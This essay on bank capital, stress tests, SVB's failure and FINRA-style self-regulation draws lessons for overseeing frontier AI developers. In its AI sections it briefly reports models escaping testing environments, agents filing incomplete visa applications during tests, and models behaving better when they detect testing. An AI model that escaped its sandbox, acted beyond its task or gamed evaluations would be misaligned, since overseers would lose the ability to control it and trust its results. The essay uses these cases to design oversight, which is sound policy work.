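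Suppose a bank has $10 million in cash, $30 million in government bonds and $60 million in business loans. Of this $100 million, $85 million came from depositors, $7 million from investors who bought the bank's own bonds, and $8 million from shareholders. The shareholders' $8 million is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses first.

Regulators compare capital with assets weighted by risk. The international rules known as Basel III generally allow a weight of zero for cash and the safest government bonds, and many business loans have a weight of 100%:

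capital ratio = $8 million / (0 × $40 million + 1 × $60 million) = 13.3%

The minimum is 8%, and a buffer of 2.5% brings the normal requirement to 10.5%. The table shows what happens under American rules as more of the loans go bad.

| Loans lost | Capital left | Capital ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | $6.5 million | 11.1% | None |
| $2.5 million | $5.5 million | 9.6% | Limits on dividends and bonuses |
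| $4 million | $4 million | 7.1% | The bank must submit a plan to rebuild its capital |
| $6.5 million | $1.5 million | 2.8% | Regulators generally have to close the bank within 90 days |

In the last row, depositors and bondholders have not yet lost anything. Regulators close the bank while it still has $1.5 million in capital because they may find more bad loans once they look closely.

Capital also changes which risks shareholders want to take. For example, a bank might consider an investment that is equally likely to gain $5 million or lose $6 million. Shareholders with $8 million at stake would lose $500,000 on average, so they would turn it down. Shareholders with only $2 million at stake would accept it, because they could lose no more than $2 million and would gain $1.5 million on average. The bank's creditors would bear the rest of any loss.

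### Stress tests

The capital ratio describes the bank today, but a recession could hurt many of its borrowers at once. In a stress test, the supervisor writes a scenario, such as unemployment reaching 10% and property prices falling by a third. Analysts then estimate the bank's losses and earnings in that scenario and recalculate the ratio.

If a tenth of the loans became worthless, the bank would lose $6 million. If it earned $1.2 million from its other business over the same period, its capital would fall to $3.2 million, or 5.9% of the remaining $54 million in loans. To finish at the 8% minimum, it would have to start with about $9.1 million, which is $1.1 million more than it has. It can raise that money now, while investors are still willing to supply it.

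In the spring of 2009, the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American banks and found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital between them. It published the results for each bank, and nine of the ten had met their targets by November.

### Planning for a bank's failure

If the bank loses $9 million so quickly that regulators cannot close it in time, its shareholders lose everything and it owes $1 million more than it has. In an ordinary bankruptcy, a court might freeze the bank's payments for months, so companies that kept their payroll money there could not pay their staff.

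A resolution plan, or "living will", describes how to avoid this. Regulators could take over the bank on a Friday night, cancel the old shares, charge the $1 million shortfall to the bondholders and convert the other $6 million of bonds into new shares. The bank would then have $91 million in assets, $85 million in deposits and $6 million in capital. Its capital ratio would be 11.8%, and it could open on Monday with its depositors' money intact. The plan must also identify the staff, computer systems and contracts that the bank needs to keep running.

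Authorities have little experience of carrying out a resolution plan for a very large bank. Switzerland had one for Credit Suisse, but when the bank neared collapse in March 2023, the government arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to buy it.

### How often regulators let firms fail

None of these tools is meant to prevent every failure. Solvency II, the European Union's directive on insurers, for example, requires them to hold enough capital to limit their chance of insolvency to one in 200 each year. If an insurer's capital falls below that level, supervisors can intervene step by step. If it falls below a second, lower level and the insurer cannot quickly restore it, the insurer loses its license.

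Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (2023), which supervises banks and insurers, says it does "not seek to operate a zero-failure regime" and holds that insurers should be allowed to fail if they do so in an orderly way. When an insurer fails, another company may take over its policies, and a compensation scheme protects eligible customers up to certain limits. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the authority also required some insurers to analyze by June 30, 2026, how they could leave the market while still solvent.

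If 200 insurers each have a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year, then

expected failures = 200 × 0.005 = 1 per year

If 200 insurers each have a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year, an average of one will fail per year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A country can tolerate that if customers still get paid. Correlated failures would be much worse, even with the same average, because all 200 insurers could fail together once in 200 years.

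A 0.5% annual chance of failure would also be far too high if each failure were irreversible. Suppose five AI developers each had a 0.5% annual chance of causing a lethal pandemic. Over ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. Reducing that chance to one in 1,000 would require each developer's annual risk to be about one in 50,000.

Nobody can measure such a small probability from experience, and even one in 200 is difficult. Frezal (2017) points out in *Insurance Regulation* that 200 years earlier Europe was just ending the Napoleonic Wars, and that storms, buildings, transport and law have all changed since. The directive, as reproduced in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, requires insurers to count only "all quantifiable risks". A risk that nobody can quantify may therefore add nothing to the capital an insurer has to hold,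 however dangerous it is.

### Why capital rules failed in 2008

Banks already had to meet minimum capital requirements before 2008, but their models often underestimated how many mortgages could default together. Banks packaged mortgages into bonds, then packaged many of those bonds into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The safest slice of a CDO lost money only if very many borrowers defaulted.

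Suppose a slice loses money only if four borrowers all default, and each has a 10% chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the slice has a one in 10,000 chance of a loss. If all four would default together because of a fall in house prices, the chance is one in ten. The rating agency Standard & Poor's had estimated a 0.12% chance that a top-rated CDO would default within five years. About 28% of them did, according to internal figures that the statistician Nate Silver cites.

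Supervisors also looked at firms mostly one at a time. After losing $4 million, the bank in the example could restore its capital ratio to 10.5% by selling $17.9 million of its loans. This is sensible for one bank, but if every bank sells loans at once, prices fall, and a 5% drop would cost this bank another $900,000. Other banks that own similar loans may then have to record losses and sell too.

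Good capital ratios also failed to reassure lenders. The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 when lenders stopped renewing its short-term loans. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, said the bank had stayed well above its capital requirements until it agreed to a takeover.

Many of the risks were outside regulated banks. Paech writes in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* that regulators could see almost none of the roughly $60 trillion in bank-like business.

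The insurance group AIG made the mistake of covering risks that could produce losses at the same time, like an insurer that covers only houses on one coast. One of its units sold credit default swaps on more than $500 billion of debt. In return for regular payments, it promised to compensate buyers if the debt went bad. These contracts worked much like insurance, but the law did not treat them as insurance, so AIG did not have to hold an insurer's reserves against them. State regulators supervised its insurance companies, while a federal agency that mainly supervised savings banks was responsible for the group as a whole.

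As the housing market fell, AIG had to give its customers more and more collateral. In September 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion, and the government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion. The Treasury eventually reported a profit of $22.7 billion on the rescue, so for taxpayers the loss was recoverable.

Banks did not compensate the wider economy for its losses from the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the crisis had cost the United States between $6 trillion and $14 trillion in lost output. The consulting firm BCG calculated that banks worldwide had paid about $321 billion in penalties from the crisis to the end of 2016. That is about 5% of the lower American estimate, even though it includes penalties in other countries and for unrelated misconduct, such as rigging interest rates.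 Nobody was legally liable for much of the lost output, so a carpenter who lost his job when building stopped, for example, usually could not sue anyone for his lost wages.

### Silicon Valley Bank

After 2008, regulators raised capital requirements and made stress tests and resolution plans routine for large banks. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) still failed in March 2023, with about $212 billion in assets. It had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 by taking deposits from technology companies and had invested much of the money in long-term bonds.

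Those bonds were safe from default but could still lose value if interest rates rose. Suppose the $30 million of government bonds in the earlier example pay 1.5% a year for ten years. If new bonds pay 4%, investors will pay only about 80 cents on the dollar for the old ones, and the bank will have lost about $6 million of its $8 million in capital. But accounting and capital rules let many banks leave such losses out of their capital until they sell the bonds, so the bank's official capital ratio could still be 13.3%. SVB's unrecorded losses were larger than its capital, and 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*.

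Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals, starting in July 2022, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review. Its managers responded by trying to arrange more funding, but they also switched to less demanding assumptions in the tests. When SVB exceeded its limit on interest rate risk, they changed their assumption about how long depositors would stay. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank if rates rose.

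The supervisors had seen warnings too. By the time SVB failed, they had 31 unresolved criticisms of the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks. Yet in August 2022 they rated its ability to meet withdrawals as satisfactory. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required SVB to fix its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

The Federal Reserve had not yet given SVB a supervisory stress test. Banks that grew past $100 billion in assets had a long transition period, so SVB's first test would have been in 2024. Even an earlier test might have missed the danger, because SVB was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and the severe scenario that the Federal Reserve published in February 2022 kept short-term rates near zero.

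On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. The next day, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits. In 2008, depositors took 16 days to withdraw $19 billion from Washington Mutual. SVB could have asked the Federal Reserve for an emergency loan, but it had not tested the process in 2022 and did not have the right collateral ready.

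Officials disagree about why supervisors were so slow. The 2023 review, led by Michael Barr, partly blamed looser rules adopted from 2018 onward and pressure to collect more evidence before criticizing a bank. In September 2026, his successor, Michelle Bowman, released preliminary findings from an outside review that rejected this explanation and instead blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and confusion about who could make decisions, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the outside review of trying to "rewrite history". She had earlier objected to the firm that conducted it because of its connections to Randal Quarles, who led supervision when the rules changed.

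Outsiders could not yet check the new findings in full because the Federal Reserve had not published the whole report. The two explanations are also partly compatible, since Barr's review described supervisors who kept gathering evidence and waiting for consensus. But a cautious culture cannot explain why SVB's first stress test was not due until 2024, because the written rules set that timing.

In October, Bowman said that none of the 54 formal criticisms supervisors had issued to SVB since 2019 addressed its core interest rate and liquidity risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. That seems too strong, because the 2023 review lists six criticisms of how SVB managed liquidity and one of its interest rate models. A more accurate complaint would be that supervisors criticized the bank's methods for measuring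 risk without making it reduce the risk.

Seru's column on AI and bank supervision, *الذكاء الاصطناعي وتحسين الرقابة على المصارف*, offers a reason that fits both reviews. A supervisor who acts and is wrong will face criticism from the bank and politicians. If she waits, the problem may go away, or appear so much later that nobody blames her. Seru suggests using AI to flag banks whose condition is getting worse, so that a supervisor who decides to wait has to explain why.

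### What would work for AI developers

Regulators can set a capital requirement only if they can measure a company's exposure in money, as they can for some AI businesses. Suppose a company's AI agents make $10 billion in payments a year, and tests and past errors suggest that 1% of the money could be misdirected in a very bad year. A regulator could require the company to hold $100 million to repay customers. This would work much like a bank's capital, as long as the 1% estimate was roughly right.

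Requiring an AI developer to hold an extra $50 billion in capital would let it compensate more people and might make it more careful, since it would have more to lose. But the money would not slow the spread of a pathogen or delete a copied model from a stranger's computer. Regulators would also struggle to decide how much capital to require. *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, a 2023 article from the business school INSEAD, warns that finance has data on past crises while AI has none, so a numerical measure of AI risk could miss the most important dangers. AI incidents have produced more data since then, but there is still no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency.

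Regulation also gives governments time to agree on a response to a banking crisis. The liquidity coverage ratio requires large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Depositors left Silicon Valley Bank so fast that a response within 30 days may be too slow, and INSEAD researchers think governments and companies would need to respond to a serious AI crisis within a day. A similar rule for AI could require a hospital to be able to work for a week without its usual AI model. That would help if the model went offline or its developer had to shut it down, but not if someone had stolen it.

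Scenario testing depends less on money because, unlike a bank's stress test, it can be useful without producing an estimate of losses. A regulator could present a developer with a scenario in which thieves have copied its newest model, or one of its agents is breaking into other companies' computers. The exercise would show who has the authority to shut the system down, how long that takes, and whether the people responsible can reach the police and the affected companies. If nobody could stop the agent for six hours, the developer would know it had to shorten that delay.

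SVB's experience suggests two rules for such exercises. The developer should not be able to make the scenario easier after failing it, which SVB's managers did with their own tests. Someone outside the regulator should also suggest scenarios, because a test cannot reveal a danger its designers left out. Developers already test models before release, but a model can pass them while the company remains unprepared for an emergency.

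Planning for a developer's failure would also be useful. If a developer goes bankrupt, its creditors may want to sell its most valuable models to the highest bidder, while the security staff who protect those models look for other jobs. A plan could name an approved company to take over, and require the developer to set aside enough money to pay for security until the takeover. It could also list the services that have to continue. For a bank, a good plan usually keeps everything open, but the safest response to a dangerous model may be to switch it off. Hospitals that depend on it would then need a replacement.

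Such a plan works only if the developer still controls the model, and it loses that control once it publishes the weights. A bank's failure is easier to contain because its deposits and loans are legal claims, which a court can transfer or cancel wherever the paperwork is.

*Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a 2026 OECD working paper by Paech and Cohen, draws lessons for technology regulators from cases in the financial crisis and digital finance. In his summary of the paper, Paech recommends that regulators require companies to report risks in advance, have the authority to act before harm occurs, and prepare for emergencies. He contrasts the improvised responses to Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers with the more orderly handling of Silicon Valley Bank.

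The comparison with SVB is only partly convincing. Regulators had well-practiced procedures for taking over a bank, but they decided over a single weekend to protect SVB's uninsured depositors. In its own review, the Federal Reserve calls the failure "disorderly". The case supports Paech's advice to prepare, but it also shows that officials may have to improvise even after years of preparation.

Paech's stronger warning is that the longer regulators wait, the harder it becomes to change how an industry works. The European Union has postponed many of its rules for high-risk AI and exempted systems already in use before the new deadlines. SVB's transition period had a similar effect, since the bank grew into a higher risk category years before that category's strictest rules would have applied.

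Size can also be a poor guide to which companies need attention. According to INSEAD's analysis, SVB was below the threshold for the Federal Reserve's strictest scrutiny, although its failure endangered other banks. A rule that covers only the largest AI developers could likewise miss a small company whose software runs a power grid. But regulators have limited staff, and when the risk is that a model could help someone build a weapon, starting with the few companies that make the most capable models is reasonable.

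Paech and Cohen conclude that governing digital technology would take resources on the scale of the financial reforms after 2008. Governments would also have to agree on what those resources are for. Paech acknowledges that financial regulators could at least agree on stability as their goal, while governments disagree about privacy, free expression and how much innovation to give up for safety.

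### Approval before sale

Financial regulators license firms, but they seldom decide whether a new product is good enough to sell. One exception is in insurance, where American states review policy forms. Posner and Weyl (2013), in *An FDA for Financial Innovation*, proposed requiring similar approval for new financial products from an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines before companies can sell them.

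The agency would ask whether people were more likely to use a product to hedge or to speculate. A farmer who fixes the price of her wheat before the harvest is hedging, because she reduces a risk she already has. If two people who neither grow nor use wheat bet on its price, both take on a new risk. Insurance law has drawn a similar line since the eighteenth century. A person can insure her own house against fire but generally not a stranger's, partly because a policy on a stranger's house would be a bet.

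*An FDA for Financial Innovation* (Weyl and Posner, 2012), an earlier version of the article, explains that finance once required some approval of this kind. A federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had to approve new derivatives before exchanges could trade them, and applicants had to show that the product served a legitimate economic purpose. The agency relaxed its approach in the 1990s, and in 2000 Congress ensured that many derivatives would stay unregulated. Between 2000 and 2008, the face value of privately traded derivatives grew from $95.2 trillion to $592 trillion. This growth does not prove that the old system would have prevented the crisis, because that system covered products traded on exchanges and AIG sold its swaps privately.

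Reason Foundation's *A Financial Products Agency is a Bad Idea* argues that an agency set up in 1998 would not have stopped the financial crisis, because few people then understood the risks of subprime mortgages. An AI regulator could face the same problem with a model whose most dangerous abilities nobody has discovered.

Requiring approval can also keep out good products. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Potential Problems with an FDA Model for Regulating Financial Products* gives the example of Massachusetts, which barred sales of Apple's first public shares because regulators thought the price was too high. The paper argues that officials have a reason to refuse too often, because they know they will be blamed if they approve a product that hurts people.

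A weaker alternative to preapproval would require companies to register new products but not to wait for permission. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Possibilities and Practicalities of Financial Product Preapproval* (2015) argues that a catalog of complex products would help regulators notice risks building up across the financial system, even if Congress never adopted an approval requirement. A register of AI models and the businesses that depend on them could similarly show how many hospitals or banks one model's failure would disrupt.

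The critics' point about blame resembles Seru's explanation for the delays at SVB, but fear of blame has opposite effects in the two systems. A bank supervisor who delays a decision lets a weak bank stay open, whereas an official who delays an approval keeps the product off the market, even if it is a useful medicine.

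## A self-regulatory body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA

Deciding whether an AI model is safe to release requires understanding it, and most people with that expertise work for the companies that build such models. One way around this problem is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), which can hire experts at industry salaries and charge the industry for the cost, while still answering to a government agency. Several proposals in 2026 used FINRA as the template for such a body.

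### How FINRA works

A company that wants to trade securities for the American public has to join FINRA. Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a business selling its shares can choose between stock exchanges with different rules, but a brokerage has nowhere else to register, so it can't choose a more lenient regulator. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

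FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

Suppose FINRA wants brokers to keep copies of their text messages to clients. FINRA drafts a rule and submits it to the SEC, which invites public comments and then approves or rejects it, often within a few months. A minor change to the rule can take effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules.

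FINRA's examiners then check whether firms are keeping the messages. A broker who has deleted messages faces the same disciplinary and appeals process as the one who misled the retired client.

### How the SEC gained control

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges to do much of their own policing. Many shares traded outside the exchanges, between dealers who quoted prices to one another. The Maloney Act of 1938 let those dealers regulate themselves too, which led to the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor. William O. Douglas, then SEC chairman, wanted the exchanges to take the lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", as the Cato Institute quotes him.

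The self-regulators did not always do enough, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over them. More of their rules and disciplinary decisions became subject to SEC approval or review, and the SEC gained more authority to change their rules and write its own. Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). FINRA was formed in 2007, when the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its members (Gruver, *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, 2026).

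Congress took 37 years after the Maloney Act to strengthen the SEC's control, and 45 years to make membership generally compulsory. It was able to learn that slowly because the securities industry survived its scandals.

### The proposals of 2026

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in April. He argues mainly that competition discourages careful testing, because a developer that spends an extra month testing a model releases it a month later and may lose customers to a less careful rival. If developers agreed among themselves to test for longer, they might break antitrust law. An SRO with an exemption from that law could impose the same tests on everyone. In his example, a model that scores above a threshold on a biological risk test would need further tests before release. If the developer released the model without those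 tests, the SRO could suspend it and fine the company.

In June Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which would begin more modestly. Under Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework. If the framework promised a test of whether the model could help make biological weapons, the auditor would check that the developer had run the test. The auditor would not decide whether the model was too dangerous to release. Developers could fix problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence.

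Google's paper suggests that stricter audits of the models themselves could become compulsory once the FARO agrees on standards. Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, describes the audits simply as voluntary (Walker, 2026, in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*).

Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, went further in July. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes a standards body that would test the models themselves. Developers would at first share their most capable models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological threats, and look for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release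 it in the United States.

The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually keep some of them secret, so that developers could not tailor their models to the tests. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the developers. Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). His phrase "up to 30 days" sets only a maximum, so a law would need to add a minimum to prevent a developer from handing over a model, say, two days before its release.

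Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator similar to FINRA that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The report, which Claims Journal republished, relied on anonymous sources and did not specify which tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

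The administration had already been regulating AI ad hoc. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic disable its newest models, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without any established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of its next model. Both companies considered the government's demands excessive. A permanent regulator would at least let developers know the rules in advance.

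### The accord, the task force and the new Congress

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law creating such a body. Trump called the commitments in September's voluntary White House accord "morally binding", according to MeriTalk (2026), but a company that breaks them faces no legal penalty. The accord therefore lacks the compulsory membership and enforceable rules that give FINRA its power over brokers.

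On October 4 Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. He oversaw FINRA as chairman of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. The force will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It must report within 120 days, by February 1, 2027.

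Clayton's public comments in October mainly concerned what happens after something goes wrong, although his background makes a FINRA-style proposal easy to imagine. He wanted a process for reporting incidents and was considering making reports mandatory. He also said developers are responsible if their products hack other organizations' websites.

Democrats will control Congress from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats will therefore need Republican support to pass most AI laws, and considerably more of it if Trump objects. AP reports that he has encouraged the industry to police itself and resisted measures that might slow it down.

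### Policing brokers and testing models

The proposals copy FINRA's organization but give the new body a different job. FINRA mostly monitors thousands of brokers who repeatedly do similar things, and punishes those who break the rules. Hassabis's standards body would mostly judge whether a new product was safe enough to release.

FINRA checks some things in advance. A new brokerage must submit its business plan and finances, and FINRA generally has 180 days to decide whether to admit it. Brokers have to pass exams. During its first year, a firm must file advertisements for the general public at least ten business days before using them. When a company first sells shares to the public, FINRA normally has to confirm that it does not object to the underwriters' pay.

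In all these cases FINRA compares an application, an exam paper or a fee with a standard it already has. It does not judge whether an investment is good. If Anthropic goes public, FINRA would normally review what the company's bankers earn from the sale, but it would leave investors to judge the shares. AI evaluators, by contrast, would have to discover what a new model can do, including things its developer has not noticed.

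FINRA can also afford to miss some offenders. Suppose an AI regulator tests 20 models a year, 2% of them have a hidden ability that could lead to a disaster, and the tests catch 90% of those. Each model then has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous and passing anyway. Over ten years and 200 models,

chance of releasing at least one dangerous model = 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

A regulator that caught 90% of dishonest brokers would be doing very well, and restitution could repair some of the damage the others did. If AI tests wrongly failed 5% of about 200 safe models over a decade, they would hold back about ten. Stricter tests would let fewer dangerous models through but hold back more safe ones.

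FINRA receives a steady flow of complaints that show where its rules are failing. The AI regulator in this example would see only about four dangerous models in ten years, too few to show whether its tests catch 90% of such models.

A short review can also miss less extreme faults. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, testers who run 100,000 ordinary conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it. A released model that handles 100 million conversations a day will show it about 100 times on the first day. Testers are more likely to find a fault if they know what to look for, because they can test for it directly, for example by asking the model for help with a virus. They are less likely to find it if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

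Some harm happens before a model is released. Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026, according to a New York Times report that MeriTalk cites. The Cato Institute mentions other incidents in which models escaped their developers' testing environments. A regulator that first saw such models 30 days before release could have missed these incidents.

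FINRA's routine examinations are a better guide for overseeing frontier AI than its advance reviews. Its examiners look at how a firm supervises staff and keeps records while the firm is doing business. AI examiners could check who has access to an unreleased model, whether its logs show attempts to leave the test environment, and how quickly someone could shut it down. These are part of a developer's daily work, and examiners can compare them across companies and over time.

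In his July article, Thomas wants the SRO to audit developers at every stage, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Even models that only the developer uses would have to pass safety tests. Hassabis would encourage developers to secure their systems and vet important staff, but would require tests only for models they want to release. The comparison with FINRA is strongest for oversight of developers' internal practices, which Hassabis's proposal leaves largely voluntary.

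FINRA's penalties work because firms want to stay in business. A self-regulatory body for AI could order a developer to switch off a model that runs on the developer's own servers. But if the developer has published the model's weights, expelling the company would not remove the copies. Testing the model before publication would be the last chance to prevent harm, because any later penalty could only discourage other developers.

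Thomas would let American companies deploy an open-weight model only if it was on a register of models that had passed the required tests. The companies would also have to confirm, under penalty, that they had not weakened the model's safeguards. A bank would probably comply, but a criminal running the model on his own computer would not. Thomas accepts that such rules would control businesses better than individuals, so they would reduce accidents at hospitals and banks more than they would hinder a terrorist.

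### What the electric grid adds

Google and Thomas also point to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a self-regulatory organization that writes reliability rules for the electric grid under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC is a closer match for AI than FINRA in one respect, because a mistake at one company can cut off power to millions of people who are not its customers.

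In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while a software fault kept an alarm from warning the operators. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) already had standards to prevent such failures, but they were voluntary, and investigators found that companies had violated several of them. Congress made compliance compulsory in 2005, and the first binding standards took effect in 2007. Companies can be fined more than $1 million a day for violations.

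NERC can set useful standards in advance because engineers understand how the grid fails. For example, they can simulate whether the grid would keep running if it suddenly lost its largest power plant. NERC also studies small disturbances for signs of larger ones. AI examiners could similarly study reports of agents that escape from tests, but they have no equally reliable way to calculate how much worse the next escape could be.

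Even a compulsory system can respond too slowly. After cold weather caused blackouts in Texas in 2011, federal and NERC staff recommended that power companies protect their plants against freezing, but NERC left the details to voluntary guidance. In February 2021 a much colder storm cut off power to more than 4.5 million homes in Texas, and the state attributed 246 deaths to it. FERC approved compulsory cold-weather standards that August. Texas regulators could also have acted earlier.

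FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, but Thomas points out that FERC cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. He would let the AI supervisor set the SRO a deadline and put its own rule into effect if the SRO did not produce a good enough one. He thinks the SRO would otherwise be tempted to write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop.

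### Whether the developers would control their regulator

Nasdaq dealers in the early 1990s showed what can happen when an industry has too much influence over its regulator. They quoted prices in eighths of a dollar but avoided odd eighths for many popular stocks, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares could pay an extra $125. After two economists exposed the pattern in 1994, the SEC found that the NASD had failed to police its dealers properly. Thomas says the scandal led the SEC to require more varied boards, with seats for the public.

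Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, agree with Steele, a former Treasury official, that self-regulation cannot replace public oversight. They point out that FINRA enforces laws that Congress has written over nearly a century. A broker who defrauds a client breaks federal law whether or not FINRA has a rule against fraud. Federal law has no comparable definition of an AI model that is too dangerous to release, so a self-regulatory body for AI might have to write the standard as well as enforce it. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC overseeing it.

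Thomas agrees that an AI SRO would need a law and a government supervisor, and he tries to limit the industry's influence through the design of the board. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors together, whereas in April he had proposed a seat for each company. A new independent governor would need separate majorities of the industry governors and the existing independent governors.

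That last rule gives the companies a veto over the people who are supposed to restrain them. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, which would help the board get cooperation. But developers could reject a candidate who had a record of blocking releases, and the board might slowly fill with people who readily approve them.

Developers could also influence the regulator through its funding. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, but if five AI developers paid for their regulator equally, each would provide a fifth of its budget. Thomas instead proposes a charge on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The charge would be compulsory, so no developer could threaten to withhold it.

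*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, proposes a stricter separation, in which industry money would pay for shared testing equipment but not for deciding what counts as "safe". It compares an industry-funded evaluator to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. The plan would remove a conflict of interest that Thomas's board only manages, but someone else, probably Congress, would have to pay for the standards every year.

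Thomas also argues that a small industry is easier to watch, since Bernard Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. But Madoff had chaired the Nasdaq stock market, and the SEC had received detailed warnings about him years before his fraud collapsed. Supervising only a dozen companies would help if the regulator acted on what it saw. The SEC did not act in time on Madoff, nor did the Federal Reserve on Silicon Valley Bank.

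Large developers could also use strict rules against smaller rivals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that they already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers may not. Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the added cost of compliance would keep few companies out. That is convincing as long as the rules apply only to such models. He would therefore let the government supervisor, not the SRO, decide which models the rules cover.

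### How much power a private body can have

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can let a private body help regulate an industry only if a government agency stays in charge. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against a law that set up a private regulator for horse racing, because the supervising agency could not change the regulator's rules. Congress amended the law within weeks to give the agency that power.

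FINRA has faced a similar challenge from Alpine Securities, a brokerage it wanted to expel. In 2024, at an early stage of the case, the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. FINRA then changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner article.

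The court's requirement that agency review come first makes sense for a brokerage, which might otherwise be out of business before the SEC could correct a mistake. The same requirement could be dangerous for AI. If an SRO discovered that a model already on sale could help someone make a pathogen, the harm might occur while the agency was still reviewing the case. A law could reduce this problem by keeping frontier models off the market until they passed their tests. A few weeks' delay would cost the developer money but would not destroy the model. For models already on sale, the supervising agency could order an emergency suspension itself.

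Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional and that this rules out an AI version of it. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president appoints officials who hold significant executive power, usually with the Senate's approval, and Morgan argues that FINRA's staff enforce federal law without such appointments. His employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made the same argument against FINRA in a pending case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*. FINRA is still operating, so Morgan's claim is a prediction about what the courts will decide.

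After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can fire the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore wants a board whose members only the board itself can remove, so that a president could not punish them for blocking a favored company's model. Morgan objects to this independence, arguing that the Constitution forbids a regulator the president cannot control. Giving the SEC or another agency the final decision would satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, but it might not satisfy Morgan, because private employees would still be investigating companies.

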